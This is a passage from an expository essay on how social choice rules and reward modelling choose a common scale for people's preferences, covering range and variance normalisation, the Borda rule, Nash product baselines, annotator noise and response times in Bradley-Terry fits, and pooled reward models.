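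Ann's ratings run from 2 to 12, Ben's from 3 to 5 and Cat's from 1 to 6. Dividing by these ranges gives each of Ben's points five times the weight of one of Ann's, and each of Cat's points twice the weight. The totals are 1 for direct, 1.3 for balanced and 2 for decline, so decline wins.

The rule meets cardinal non-comparability because Ann's rescaled scores stay the same if we multiply her ratings by any positive number or add any constant to them. The rule also satisfies strong Pareto and anonymity, so by Sen's theorem it must violate independence. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, by the philosopher Jean Baccelli, points out that part of independence still holds, since the ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two and on the distance between each person's best and worst options.

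Dhillon and Mertens describe their main change as dropping the part of independence that prevents the ranking from responding to how intense people's preferences are. They keep two weaker requirements, which d'Aspremont and Gevers restate. The first is that adding an option must not change the ranking of the existing ones if everyone finds it exactly as good as the same lottery over them. For example, a new answer rated (7, 4, 3.5) matches a coin toss between direct and decline, so it can't affect the ranking of the other three answers. The second is that if someone with no preferences at all acquires some but stays indifferent between two options, the ranking of those two must not change.

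Adding an option outside the existing range has a different effect. Suppose the assistant could also answer directly while ridiculing anyone who disagrees. Ann gives this 7 because she still gets her answer, but Ben gives it −17 and Cat gives it −44. In the table, Ann's scores are the same with and without this option.

| Option | Ann | Ben, three options | Cat, three options | Total | Ben, four options | Cat, four options | Total |
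|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 2.81 |
| Balanced | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 2.11 |
| Decline | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Ridicule | 0.5 | | | | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Direct now wins and Ridicule comes last, although nobody has changed their mind about the original three answers. Ben's range has grown from 2 to 22 and Cat's from 5 to 50, so their old disagreements with Ann count for much less. If Ann could add options to the list, she could get her way by proposing one that nobody would choose.

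Arrow had noticed this problem and called the rule "extremely unsatisfactory" because adding an option everyone considers worst can change which option comes first. That happens here too if Ann rates ridicule at 1, below her other three options. Direct still wins, with 2.81 against 2.19 for balanced and 2.09 for decline.

D'Aspremont and Gevers think the criticism loses its force if the list of options includes each person's worst imaginable outcome. Dhillon and Mertens likewise intend the set of options to include everyone's best and worst possibilities, not only the ones under discussion. New options would then fall within the existing ranges. But somebody would have to decide what counts as possible, and that decision would determine how much weight each person gets.

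The problem remains if we replace the sum with the minimum, a version Baccelli calls relative egalitarianism. With three options, balanced wins because its lowest score is 0.2, while direct and decline each give someone a score of 0. When ridicule is added, direct's lowest score rises to 0.9 and it wins instead.

### Scaling by variance

Variance normalisation uses all of a person's ratings, whereas a range depends on only two. We subtract each person's average rating from their ratings and divide by the standard deviation, which gives everyone's ratings the same average and spread. We then add the results across people.

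This rule also meets cardinal non-comparability and violates independence. With three options, the totals are −1.13 for direct, −0.30 for balanced and 1.43 for decline. Adding ridicule as a fourth option changes them to 2.44, 0.57 and 0.24, so here too direct replaces decline as the option with the highest total.

Variance normalisation is also sensitive to copies. If the assistant can word the balanced answer in many ways that people rate identically, each wording enters the average and the standard deviation. If the list contains 200 wordings of balanced, 200 of decline and one of direct, direct now wins. Ann rates balanced and decline almost the same, so most of her ratings lie close together, her standard deviation falls, and her strong preference for direct counts for more. Copies don't affect range normalisation, because they leave the best and worst ratings unchanged.

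We can weight responses by how often a model produces them instead of counting every wording equally. A bad response that the model almost never produces then has less effect, unless it is extremely bad. But this makes each person's weight depend on how often the model produces each response, and training changes those frequencies.

### Scaling by rank

The Borda rule goes further and discards the sizes of the ratings. Each person's worst option scores 0, the next scores 1, and so on, and we add up the scores. The totals are 2 for direct, 3 for balanced and 4 for decline, in the same proportions as the probabilities that defined the rule earlier.

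The Borda rule uses only each person's ordering of the options, so it meets even ordinal non-comparability. It violates independence, but Baccelli points out that it satisfies a weaker form, in which the ranking of two options depends only on how each person orders them and how many other options that person places between them.

Adding ridicule therefore has a smaller effect under the Borda rule, whose scores don't depend on the −44. Ann places ridicule between direct and balanced, while Ben and Cat place it last. The scores become 5 for direct, 5 for balanced and 6 for decline, so decline still wins. But each further version of ridicule that people rank in the same place adds three points to direct and two each to balanced and decline. With two versions on the list, direct and decline tie at 8, and with three, direct wins by 11 to 10. Somebody who controls the list can change the result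 by adding near-copies of ridicule instead of a single extreme option.

The equal steps between neighbouring ranks are also hard to defend as a measure of anything people care about. D'Aspremont and Gevers say the steps come from a mechanical process that has nothing to do with fairness. They object less to range normalisation, because it keeps the relative sizes of each person's own gains. The Borda rule still matters for AI, since a reward model fitted to everyone's pooled comparisons can rank options the same way.

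### A baseline for the Nash product

The Nash product requires a baseline from which to measure people's gains, but not a common unit. The example has so far used a baseline of 0 for everyone. The next table shows the products for that baseline and two others.

| Baseline for Ann, Ben and Cat | Direct | Balanced | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 36 | 64 | 60 |
| −10, 0, 0 | 66 | 224 | 360 |
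| 0, −20, −20 | 5,796 | 2,304 | 1,300 |

Each option wins under one of the baselines. The product responds to proportional changes, and lowering someone's baseline makes the same number of points a smaller proportion of their gain. Moving from decline to direct multiplies Ann's gain by 6 with a baseline of 0, but by less than 2 with a baseline of −10. So if the baseline is the assistant's current behaviour, people served badly by that behaviour have less influence over what replaces it.

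One way to avoid choosing a baseline is to use each person's worst option on the list. Direct and decline are each somebody's worst option, so both have a product of 0, and balanced wins with 2 × 1 × 3 = 6. Adding ridicule to the list lowers Ben's and Cat's baselines to −17 and −44, and direct then wins with 9,000, against 2,016 for balanced and 0 for decline.

If the baseline doesn't depend on the list of options, adding new options doesn't change the ranking of the old ones. Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura developed the Nash product as a rule for whole societies in 1979. They proposed using a baseline that is among the worst imaginable outcomes for everybody. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2026) quotes their example, in which every member of society dies. But people would then have to say how much worse their own death is than an unhelpful answer, and the products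 would depend heavily on what they said.

The Nash product fails a different condition depending on how its baseline is set. If the baseline is an option that people rate along with the rest, the rule satisfies cardinal non-comparability but violates independence, as noted earlier. If everyone's zero is fixed in advance, the rule satisfies independence but meets only the weaker invariance condition for separate ratio scales.

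In either case the rule violates Harsanyi's independence axiom for society. With a baseline of 0, the coin toss between direct and decline has expected gains of 7, 4 and 3.5, and their product, 98, is higher than the product for any of the three answers alone. A developer who accepts Diamond's objection may welcome this, because the rule can rank sharing out the chances above choosing one person's favourite.

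### Why the list matters for a language model

A language model has no fixed list of possible responses comparable to the list of candidates in an election. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of only 100 fragments. No one could rate them all, and someone could usually write a response worse than any that has been rated.

These rules are not always defined. Baccelli notes that range normalisation requires everyone to have a best and a worst option, which may not exist when the set of options is infinite, and that the Borda rule requires each person to sort the options into finitely many ranks. These methods of setting a scale fail if people's utilities are unbounded and the set of options has no special structure.

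In practice, developers would take each person's range from the responses that annotators happened to see, so the sampling method would determine how much each person counts. The people whom the worst outputs would hurt most could end up with the least influence over all other outputs. For example, if a safety team adds abusive messages about Cat's religion to the data to teach the model to avoid them, Cat's range grows and Ann's hardly changes, so Cat loses influence over how the assistant handles ordinary questions.

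Removing the abusive messages before computing the ranges would restore Cat's influence. In the example, a filter that blocks only ridicule would likewise change the winner from direct to decline. Developers could therefore unintentionally change the assistant's ordinary answers by changing which extreme answers they include.

Gonczarowski and Segev propose to fix part of this problem by taking each person's range only from the Pareto frontier, the set of Pareto-efficient options and lotteries. All three people prefer direct to ridicule, so ridicule is not on the frontier and does not affect the ranges. Decline has a total of 2 and ranks first whether or not ridicule is on the list.

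The rule also measures how far each option falls short of the best available total, as the average loss per person in units of people's ranges on the frontier. In the example the loss is 0 for decline, 0.23 for balanced and 0.33 for direct. Gonczarowski and Segev prove that six conditions determine this measure except for the size of its unit. One is a version of independence that lets us remove options as long as everyone's best option and everyone's worst point on the frontier stay the same. If we instead require everyone's worst option overall to stay the same, the conditions give the same ranking as ordinary range normalisation.

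The remedy works only for options that another option or lottery beats for everyone. Suppose Ann enjoys the ridicule and rates it 12.5, half a point above direct. It is now her favourite option and therefore on the frontier, so Ben's and Cat's ranges grow as before. The totals are 2.76 for direct, 2.11 for balanced and 2.00 for decline. The frontier would exclude gibberish, which helps nobody, but include a cruel response that one person likes best.

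Developers could instead scale everyone's ratings using a fixed set of reference responses, so that new responses wouldn't change anyone's weight. The weights would then depend on the choice of references, and a set that contained attacks on some groups but not others would give the attacked groups less weight from the start.

### Whether these rules compare people

Dhillon and Mertens thought their theorem refuted the belief, common since Arrow, that acceptable rules need to compare utilities between people. Their rule has no dictator and gives the same result however we rescale each person's utilities.

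Marc Fleurbaey reached a similar conclusion. In a 2004 survey, he and Peter Hammond suggested that the most promising response to Arrow's theorem may be to give up independence. They thought comparisons of welfare would be useful if available, but not essential. They granted that rules like Borda's must compare people in some respect, but doubted that this was a deep point, because even choosing a dictator involves comparing something. In 2005, Fleurbaey and Philippe Mongin added that economists who favor rules of this general kind want to compare things such as wealth or economic position, which are not amounts of welfare.

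Baccelli agrees that the old claim is false as originally stated, but argues that a broader version is true. Under cardinal non-comparability we can't compare Ann's gain with Cat's, but we can still say that the balanced option lies a fifth of the way from Ann's worst option to her best, and three fifths of the way from Cat's worst to hers. Rescaling each person's utilities separately doesn't change these fractions, so it is meaningful to say Cat's is larger. Range normalisation adds up differences between such fractions, and Baccelli counts these as comparisons of welfare. The Borda rule compares ranks instead, which he classes as other information about people.

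On this view, giving up independence makes comparisons between people possible, because a person's other options provide the endpoints or ranks needed to compare their preferences with someone else's. Arrow came to think that irrelevant alternatives might be useful for this reason. Baccelli concludes that a rule that satisfies the Pareto condition and has no dictator must compare either people's welfare or some other information about them, and reads Arrow's theorem as proof of this.

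Fleurbaey may have since moved closer to this position. In a 2011 book with François Maniquet, he described his approach as constructing measures of well-being from preferences that are not themselves comparable.

The two philosophies disagree more about how to describe what the rules do than about what they do. Baccelli leaves open whether it is fair to compare fractions or ranks. Range normalisation gives the 2 points between Ben's worst and best answers the same effect as the 10 points between Ann's. A developer might defend this as giving each person an equal say, much as an election does. But if the aim is to increase people's welfare, the developer would need evidence that Ben has as much at stake as Ann, and neither person's preferences can provide it.

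## How choice noise becomes a common unit in reward learning

Reward modelling derives each person's scale from how consistently they choose, whereas range normalisation, variance normalisation and the Borda rule derive it from the list of options. People who use reward modelling usually haven't deliberately chosen to set the scale this way.

### What one person's choices reveal

Suppose Dana compares pairs of answers. Her impression of an answer x is its utility to her, u(x), plus a random error, and she picks the answer that impresses her more. If the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the difference between two errors follows a logistic distribution. She then picks x over y with probability σ((u(x) − u(y))/s), where s is her noise scale, the size of her errors in the same unit as her utilities. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based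 Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) derive the usual formula for annotators by assuming that everyone's errors have the same scale. They note that rescaling the utilities can remove this scale from the formula.

If Dana makes enough comparisons, we can estimate her probability p of picking x as precisely as we like. Solving for the utility gap gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = (u(x) − u(y))/s. We can learn only the left side, the log odds, from her choices, so we know the gap only as a multiple of her noise scale s. Tripling both her utilities and her noise scale would leave p unchanged. Doubling only her noise scale has the same effect as halving every gap, so if she had picked x 90% of the time, she would now pick it 75% of the time.

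Adding 10 to all of Dana's utilities also leaves her choice probabilities unchanged, because the 10 cancels in the subtraction. Even with perfect data, we can therefore replace each person's u with aᵢu + bᵢ, which is cardinal non-comparability. We can still compare Dana's utility gaps with one another if her noise scale is the same for every pair of options.

The missing zero matters whenever we compare levels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives an example in which the true reward for keeping an engine is 1 at low mileage and 0.2 at high mileage, and the reward for replacing it is −0.5 at either. The survey recovers rewards from preferences between keeping and replacing at each mileage, using the formula behind direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The recovered rewards for keeping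 are 0.24 at low mileage and 0.30 at high mileage. The gap between keeping and replacing is correct at each mileage, but keeping a high-mileage engine wrongly appears better than keeping a low-mileage one. Two people's fitted utilities can mislead us in the same way about who is better off, which is a problem for maximin.

### Two people with the same gap

Dana and Eli disagree about whether an AI should answer a contested question directly or decline to answer. Dana prefers a direct answer by 2 units, and Eli prefers declining by 2 units. Suppose we somehow know that these units are the same for both people. Dana's noise scale is 1 and Eli's is 2.

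| Person | True gap | Noise scale | Picks preferred answer | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 2 | 1 | 88% | 2 |
| Eli | 2 | 2 | 73% | 1 |

The true utilities tie, but the fitted ones favor the direct answer by 1. Eli would need a true gap of 4 to cancel Dana's gap of 2, so he counts half as much as she does.

If we fit each person separately with a noise scale of 1, person i's fitted utility for x is uᵢ(x)/sᵢ plus a constant. Averaging these utilities over people ranks the options by the sum of uᵢ(x)/sᵢ, because each constant affects every option equally. This is a weighted utilitarian rule in which each person's weight is the inverse of their noise scale. In the example with Ann, Ben and Cat, direct had the highest sum only if we multiplied Ann's numbers by more than 0.7. So if Ben and Cat are equally noisy and Ann is more than about 1.43 times as noisy as they are, the fitted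 utilities put decline first.

The assumption of unit comparability is easy to miss in a paper's notation. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) makes this assumption by giving all annotators errors with the same scale τ. It then sets τ to 1 "for simplicity", which is harmless because it only chooses the size of a unit that everyone already shares.

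Choices can't justify that assumption. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) argues that choices can never identify how intense one group's preferences are relative to another's, so the planner or analyst has to choose the scale.

If everyone becomes twice as noisy, all the fitted reward gaps halve and the ranking stays the same. Training still changes, because smaller gaps do less to offset the penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows that DPO's scale parameter can be converted into units of annotator noise only after the developer fixes the reward's scale relative to that penalty.

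### What the noise measures

Eli may choose less consistently because the question matters less to him. Or he may be skimming, tired, unfamiliar with the subject or unsure what the instructions mean by "better". Only the first explanation is a reason to give his welfare less weight, and his choices could look the same in every case.

Researchers interpret the inverse of the noise scale in different ways. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) treats it as an annotator's commitment, from 0 for someone who labels at random to 1 for someone fully committed. On this reading, if higher pay makes Eli read carefully enough to halve his noise scale, his fitted gap doubles although he wants the same things. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes the users whose choices vary least as those who "care most strongly (or have the most informed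 opinion)". The formula can't distinguish between these two reasons for giving someone weight.

If there is a right answer, giving more weight to consistent people can be sensible. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, a 2026 paper, compares methods that assume all annotators share the same underlying scores and that estimate how reliably each one reports them. Suppose Dana finds the right answer 88% of the time and Eli 73%, they judge independently, and both answers were equally likely to be right beforehand. Bayes' rule then weights each person's vote by the log odds that they are right. These are about 2 for Dana and 1 for Eli, the same weights they received above.

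*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) adjusts for differences between annotators in a dataset of clinicians' judgments about mental healthcare. Its model gives each clinician an offset and a slope to correct for how they use the rating scale. The model always ranked the answer preferred by the question's author among the top three of five, whereas the ordinary Bradley-Terry model sometimes ranked it lower. But contested questions have no intended answer to check the rankings against. An annotator can also be consistent without being accurate, for example by always picking the longer answer.

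One person's noise can also vary from question to question. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close in value from comparisons where an important difference is easy to overlook. In its model, the log odds of choosing one answer over the other equal the true gap in value times an attention multiplier, plus any default tendency to favor one answer. If the multiplier is the same for every comparison and there is no default tendency, limited attention only rescales the utilities. If the multiplier varies, the fitted scores can rank the answers incorrectly.

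Xing gives an example with three answers whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the evaluator picks the best answer over each of the others 60% of the time, and the second-best over the worst 88% of the time. The evaluator usually picks the better answer in every pair, but the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the second-best answer first, because the evaluator notices its advantage over the worst answer much more easily than the best answer's advantage over either of the others. More comparisons of the same kind would not correct the mistake.

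There is some evidence that people choose more consistently when their preferences are stronger. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how assistants should use what they remember about a user, had ten participants repeat some comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, including 73.9% of those where they had first called a response much better and 58.6% of those where they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, that difference could easily be due to chance. Even if it is real, it is a difference between stronger and weaker preferences, while the common-noise assumption also requires consistent people to have stronger preferences than inconsistent people.

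Developers also cannot solve the problem by dropping a few careless annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the typical annotator was routinely inconsistent in both of their datasets.

### Response time as a second signal

Response times could help separate weak preferences from careless choices. Psychologists often describe a decision with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary for one of two options. The evidence drifts toward the preferred option at speed v, which equals the utility gap. Each boundary lies at a distance b from the start, and b is larger for more cautious people. The probability of picking the preferred option is σ(2bv), so choices alone identify only the product of caution and preference strength.

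Suppose Dana has v = 2 and b = 0.5, which gives her 88%. Eli's 73% could mean that he has half her gap (v = 1) with the same caution, or that he is half as cautious (b = 0.25) with the same gap. The average response time is (b/v) × tanh(bv), where tanh rises from 0 toward 1. If Eli cares less, he should take about 20% longer than Dana on average, but if he is less cautious, he should take about 70% less time.

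Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use this idea to estimate a population's average utility even when each anonymous annotator makes only one choice. They first estimate the boundary from how rare very fast responses are. They then replace each choice with a positive or negative number, larger in magnitude for faster responses, and average the numbers. Their proof allows people's utilities to differ but assumes everyone has the same boundary, which they describe as "tantamount to" a common Bradley-Terry temperature (the noise scale).

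They tested the method on an existing dataset in which 98 participants made 13,793 choices between a smaller sum of money today and $10 after a delay of between a day and a year. The target was the average of the preferences fitted to each participant separately. With 5,000 choices, the estimate from response times had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the target, where 1 means that two sets of preferences point in the same direction. The estimate from choices alone levelled off at about 0.993 to 0.994. The angle between the estimate and the target was roughly 3.6 degrees with response times and 6.5 degrees with choices alone.

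That test can't show whether the average weights people correctly, because the target came from Bradley-Terry fits that used the same noise scale for everyone. Echenique and colleagues also left out two participants who had always chosen the same way. The Bradley-Terry model can't assign such people a finite gap, although they may have the strongest preferences.

If people's boundaries differ, the estimated boundary approaches that of the least cautious person as the data grow. Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating a separate boundary for each observable group, such as the people who used a particular annotation interface. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) instead sets everyone's boundary to 1/2, which makes the choice probability σ(v) and restores the usual unit.

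Even if the model gave each person their own boundary, someone would still have to choose the scale on which to measure that person's drift. Choices and response times can't determine this scale, because tripling a person's drift, boundary and random fluctuations would leave them all unchanged. Echenique and colleagues give everyone fluctuations of the same size, so people whose evidence is noisier would still count for less.

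*ResponseRank* (2025) also uses response times as a signal of preference strength. But when people compare language model responses, they spend much of that time reading. Echenique and colleagues can correct for a delay that is the same for everyone, but not yet for delays that vary from person to person. Standard datasets for training language models don't record response times.

### Other conventions that set a scale

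Researchers also fix the zero or the unit in other ways. The table lists the transformations of the utilities that each convention allows, if we treat the convention as a claim about how people's utilities compare.

| Convention | u may still become | Class of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Same noise scale for everyone | au + bᵢ | Unit comparability |
| An outside option worth 0 to everyone | aᵢu | Separate ratio scales |
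| Both of the above | au | Common ratio scale |
| Everyone's average worth 0 | aᵢu | Separate ratio scales |
| Everyone's best and worst equally good and bad | au + b | Full comparability |
| Everyone's average and spread the same | au + b | Full comparability |

An outside option is something people can fall back on, such as getting no answer. Aouad and colleagues set its utility to 0 for every user and assume that everyone's errors are the same size. Together, these assumptions put users' utilities on a common ratio scale. Ranking options by average utility requires only the common unit. The shared zero would matter for maximin or a Nash product, but it is hard to defend when one user has a medical emergency and another is only curious.

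Centring each person's scores on 0 is harmless for an average if everyone has a score for every option. But if Dana's scores cover only abusive answers and Eli's only good ones, centring makes the two sets look equally good on average.

Standardising each person's scores (variance normalisation) removes the inverse-noise weights, because a person's noise scale shrinks all their fitted gaps and the standard deviation of their scores by the same factor. Range normalisation, which rescales each person's scores to a common range such as −1 to 1, has the same effect. With only two options, Dana and Eli would then count equally, but with more options each person's weight again depends on which options are listed. Standardising a single reward model's scores all together does not change anyone's relative weight.

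*PEBS* (2026) takes a similar approach to ratings from 0 to 100, which some people compress, stretch or shift. It estimates an offset and a slope for each rater and pulls uncertain estimates toward those of the group. If a rater's wide spread reflects strong preferences, this kind of adjustment can remove that information along with the rating style.

The choice of unit can have large effects even in a single set of scores. *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark that penalises some errors more than others, fits a Bradley-Terry model to comparisons, subtracts the median score and converts the scores into costs with an exponential function. It sets the median cost to 2, and the others range from 0.07 to about 105. If the comparisons had been half as noisy, all the fitted scores would have doubled and the highest cost would have been about 5,500, with the median still at 2.

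### The case for a common noise scale

Some economists have defended noise as a unit of welfare. In 1881, Francis Edgeworth suggested comparing people's pleasures by counting the smallest differences each person can notice. Argenziano and Gilboa (2019), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, develop this idea into a theory of weighted utilitarianism based on choices alone. In a 2016 draft, *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, they weight each person by the inverse of that person's just noticeable difference.

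If noticing a difference means choosing correctly 75% of the time, the just noticeable difference in the Bradley-Terry model is about 1.1 times a person's noise scale. Inverse-noise weighting then follows Edgeworth's proposal exactly, and Dana counts twice as much as Eli because she notices differences half as large. But Dana may just have had more practice comparing answers, which wouldn't make a good answer worth more to her.

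A better defence assumes only that people's noise is unrelated to their preferences, not that everyone has the same noise scale. Over a large population, the inverse-noise weights then leave the ranking unchanged. Suppose half the population prefers direct to decline by 2, and the other half prefers decline by 2.5. The true average favors decline by 0.25. If half the people on each side have a noise scale of 1 and the rest have a scale of 1.5, the fitted average still favors decline, by 0.21.

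If instead everyone who prefers decline has a noise scale of 1.5 and everyone else has a scale of 1, the fitted average favors direct by 0.17. This could happen if most of the people who prefer decline are reading in a second language. More comparisons from the same people would only make us more confident in the wrong ranking.

Developers could look for such a pattern with golden questions, whose answers they already know. If Dana gets 95% of them right and Eli 80%, their log odds are about 2.9 and 1.4, which suggests Eli is about twice as noisy. Multiplying his fitted utilities by 2.1, the ratio of the two log odds, would correct for this, but only if the right answers matter equally to both of them and Eli is no noisier on contested questions than on easy ones.

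## What a pooled reward model combines

Fitting a separate Bradley-Terry model to each annotator and averaging the results would give a weighted sum of people's utilities. Developers usually fit a pooled reward model to everyone's comparisons instead, which averages people's choices. Averaging choices rather than utilities can change which response ranks first, even if everyone has the same noise scale.

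### Averaging choices

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat rate the three answers as before, and each has a noise scale of 1 point. The table shows how often each would pick the first option in each pair. A pooled fit uses only the averages in the last column.

| Comparison | Ann | Ben | Cat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline over direct | 0% | 88% | 99% | 62% |
| Decline over balanced | 12% | 73% | 88% | 58% |
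| Balanced over direct | 0% | 73% | 95% | 56% |

Decline wins both of its comparisons, and the pooled reward model ranks it first. But direct has the highest sum of utilities, 16 against 13 for decline, and averaging three separate fits would have put it first. Ann gains 10 points if the assistant answers directly instead of declining, while Cat loses 5. However, Ann picks direct almost 100% of the time and Cat picks decline 99% of the time, so their choices nearly cancel out and Ben's milder preference decides the result.

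If everyone's noise scale were 10 points, the average choices would favor direct over decline by 52% to 48%, and the pooled model would rank the options in the same order as their summed utilities. The logistic function is almost a straight line for small utility gaps, so averaging choices there is nearly the same as averaging utilities. It flattens out for large gaps because the probability of choosing an option can't exceed 100%.

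### Why the scores follow the Borda rule

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that, with unlimited data and an unconstrained score for each response, a pooled Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda scores. Suppose developers draw both responses in each pair independently from the same distribution, and let p(y, z) be the share of people who choose y over z. Raising the score r(y) slightly improves the fit if y wins more often than the model predicts, on average over its rivals, and worsens the fit if y wins less often. At the best fit, neither raising nor lowering r(y) helps, so the predicted win rate σ(r(y) − r(z)), averaged over rivals z, must equal the average of p(y, z), which is y's Borda score.

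Let f(t) be the average win rate that the model predicts for a response with score t. Since f is the same for every response and always increases with t, a response has a higher fitted score exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The fitted model need not match the vote share in any single comparison. If Ann, Ben and Cat always choose the option they prefer, decline beats both balanced and direct, and balanced beats direct, each by two votes to one. The fitted scores are 0.47 for decline, 0 for balanced and −0.47 for direct. These scores imply that decline beats balanced 61% of the time and direct 72% of the time. The actual rate is 67% in both cases, which the model matches only on average.

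No scores could match all three comparisons. A two-to-one win requires a gap of ln 2, about 0.69. If decline led balanced by that much and balanced led direct by that much, decline would lead direct by about 1.39, but the third comparison requires a gap of only 0.69. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that in such cases the fit finds the closest Bradley-Terry approximation to the choice shares. Closeness is measured by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, with more weight on pairs that people compare more often.

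The result is older than RLHF. The equation that matches predicted and observed wins appears in a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on ranking the players in a tournament. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. They assumed that the choices followed the model. Lowell Bruce Anderson and colleagues stated the link with the Borda rule in nearly its present form in 2009, and Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues later applied it to RLHF.

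### Invariance and independence

If people always pick the response they prefer, the choice shares depend only on each person's ranking of the responses. The pooled fit therefore satisfies ordinal non-comparability. It also satisfies anonymity and weak Pareto, so by Arrow's theorem it must violate independence of irrelevant alternatives.

When choices are noisy, the strength of people's preferences also affects which option wins. Dividing everyone's ratings by 10 has the same effect as raising everyone's noise scale from 1 to 10, which changed the winner from "decline" to "direct". Under unit comparability, full comparability or a common ratio scale, this division only changes the unit, so it should not change the winner. The pooled fit therefore violates all three conditions, although adding a separate constant to each person's ratings never affects it.

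We could defend the pooled fit as Nebel defends the Kolm-Pollak rules, by treating the noise scale as a constant with a unit and converting it along with the ratings. But a designer chooses the constant in a Kolm-Pollak rule for ethical reasons, whereas the noise scale depends on things like how carefully the annotators read.

Because independence is violated, the choice of comparisons affects the ranking. When we added an answer that ridicules people who disagree, three near-copies of it were enough to move direct above decline under the Borda rule. With a reward model, sampling ridicule more often can have the same effect without any copies. If people always choose the answer they prefer, direct comes first when ridicule makes up more than 40% of the sampled responses and the other three answers are sampled equally often.

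Language models tend to produce near-copies by wording the same answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia and colleagues that weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Twenty paraphrases of one answer then share roughly the weight of a single answer. The remedy requires a measure of distance between responses, so the developers must decide when two answers count as the same.

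### Replacing disagreement with a majority label

Developers often reduce each comparison to a majority vote before fitting the model. Halpern and colleagues explain that the fitted model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many pairwise majority contests they win. In the example, "decline" wins two contests, "balanced" wins one and "direct" wins none.

A 51% majority now has the same effect as a unanimous vote, so the labels contain even less information about how strongly people feel. But the ridicule answer can no longer help the direct answer. Decline has a majority against ridicule and both other answers, so it stays first however often ridicule appears.

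The Copeland rule still violates independence. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the three responses tie with one win each. If we add a fourth response that loses to A but beats B and C, A moves above B. When the majorities do form a consistent ranking, majority labels also don't determine the size of the reward gaps. The model can always improve its fit by widening the gaps, so their final size depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large scores.

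### Strong preferences count for less

Aouad and colleagues show that a pooled fit can badly misjudge average utility. Suppose 70% of users gain 1 from a new response, relative to the current one, 30% lose 3, and everyone's noise scale is 1. The average change in utility is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so a utilitarian would reject the new response. But the first group picks it 73% of the time and the second group 5%, which is about 53% overall. Its learned reward relative to the current response is therefore positive, at ln(0.526/0.474), or about 0.10.

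If the 30% lose 30 instead of 3, the average utility falls to −8.3, but the pooled choice rate falls only to 51%, because that group's rate was already close to zero. The learned reward therefore stays positive however much they lose.

Aouad and colleagues also derive a general formula for the case in which utilities are linear in a response's features and the feature differences between paired responses follow a normal distribution. Each person then has a vector of feature weights, and the pooled fit points in the direction of a weighted average of these vectors. Each vector counts in proportion to the average of p(1 − p) over the comparisons, where p is that person's chance of picking one of the two responses. The variance of the choice, p(1 − p), is 0.25 for someone who is equally likely to pick either response, about 0.1 for someone who picks one 88% of the time, and about 0.01 for someone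 who picks one 99% of the time.

People whose choices are nearly certain therefore get the smallest weights, but they still affect the fit. As someone's preferences get stronger, their weight shrinks only as fast as the vector it multiplies grows, so their influence levels off at a fixed size instead of vanishing. Aouad and colleagues' conclusion that the fit ignores these people in the limit overstates what their formula implies. Similarly, the 30% in the example still pull the choice rate down from 73% to 51%.

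The discount partly offsets the extra weight that consistent people get from separate fits. Averaging separate fits gave Dana twice as much influence as Eli, whose utility gap was equal but whose choices were twice as noisy. A pooled fit reduces that ratio to about 1.65, although neither weighting was chosen for its fairness. The ratio is 1.65 because Dana picks her preferred answer 38 percentage points more often than chance, compared with 23 points for Eli.

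### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose changing the loss function. The usual logistic loss depends on the size of the score gap the model assigns to each comparison. Their sign estimator instead maximizes only the number of comparisons that the scores put in the right order.

Ranking each pair of responses by majority choice recovers the order of their average utilities if people's differences from the average are symmetric, meaning that a deviation in one direction is as common as an equal deviation in the opposite direction. People then choose each response half the time if the two have the same average utility, and otherwise choose the one with the higher average more than half the time. Many economic models of varied preferences assume normal distributions, which are symmetric. The ordinary pooled fit can still get the order wrong when the differences are symmetric.

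The two groups above violate it. Of the users, 70% are 1.2 above the average of −0.2 and 30% are 2.8 below it. With a 53% majority for the new response, the sign estimator would make the same mistake as the ordinary fit.

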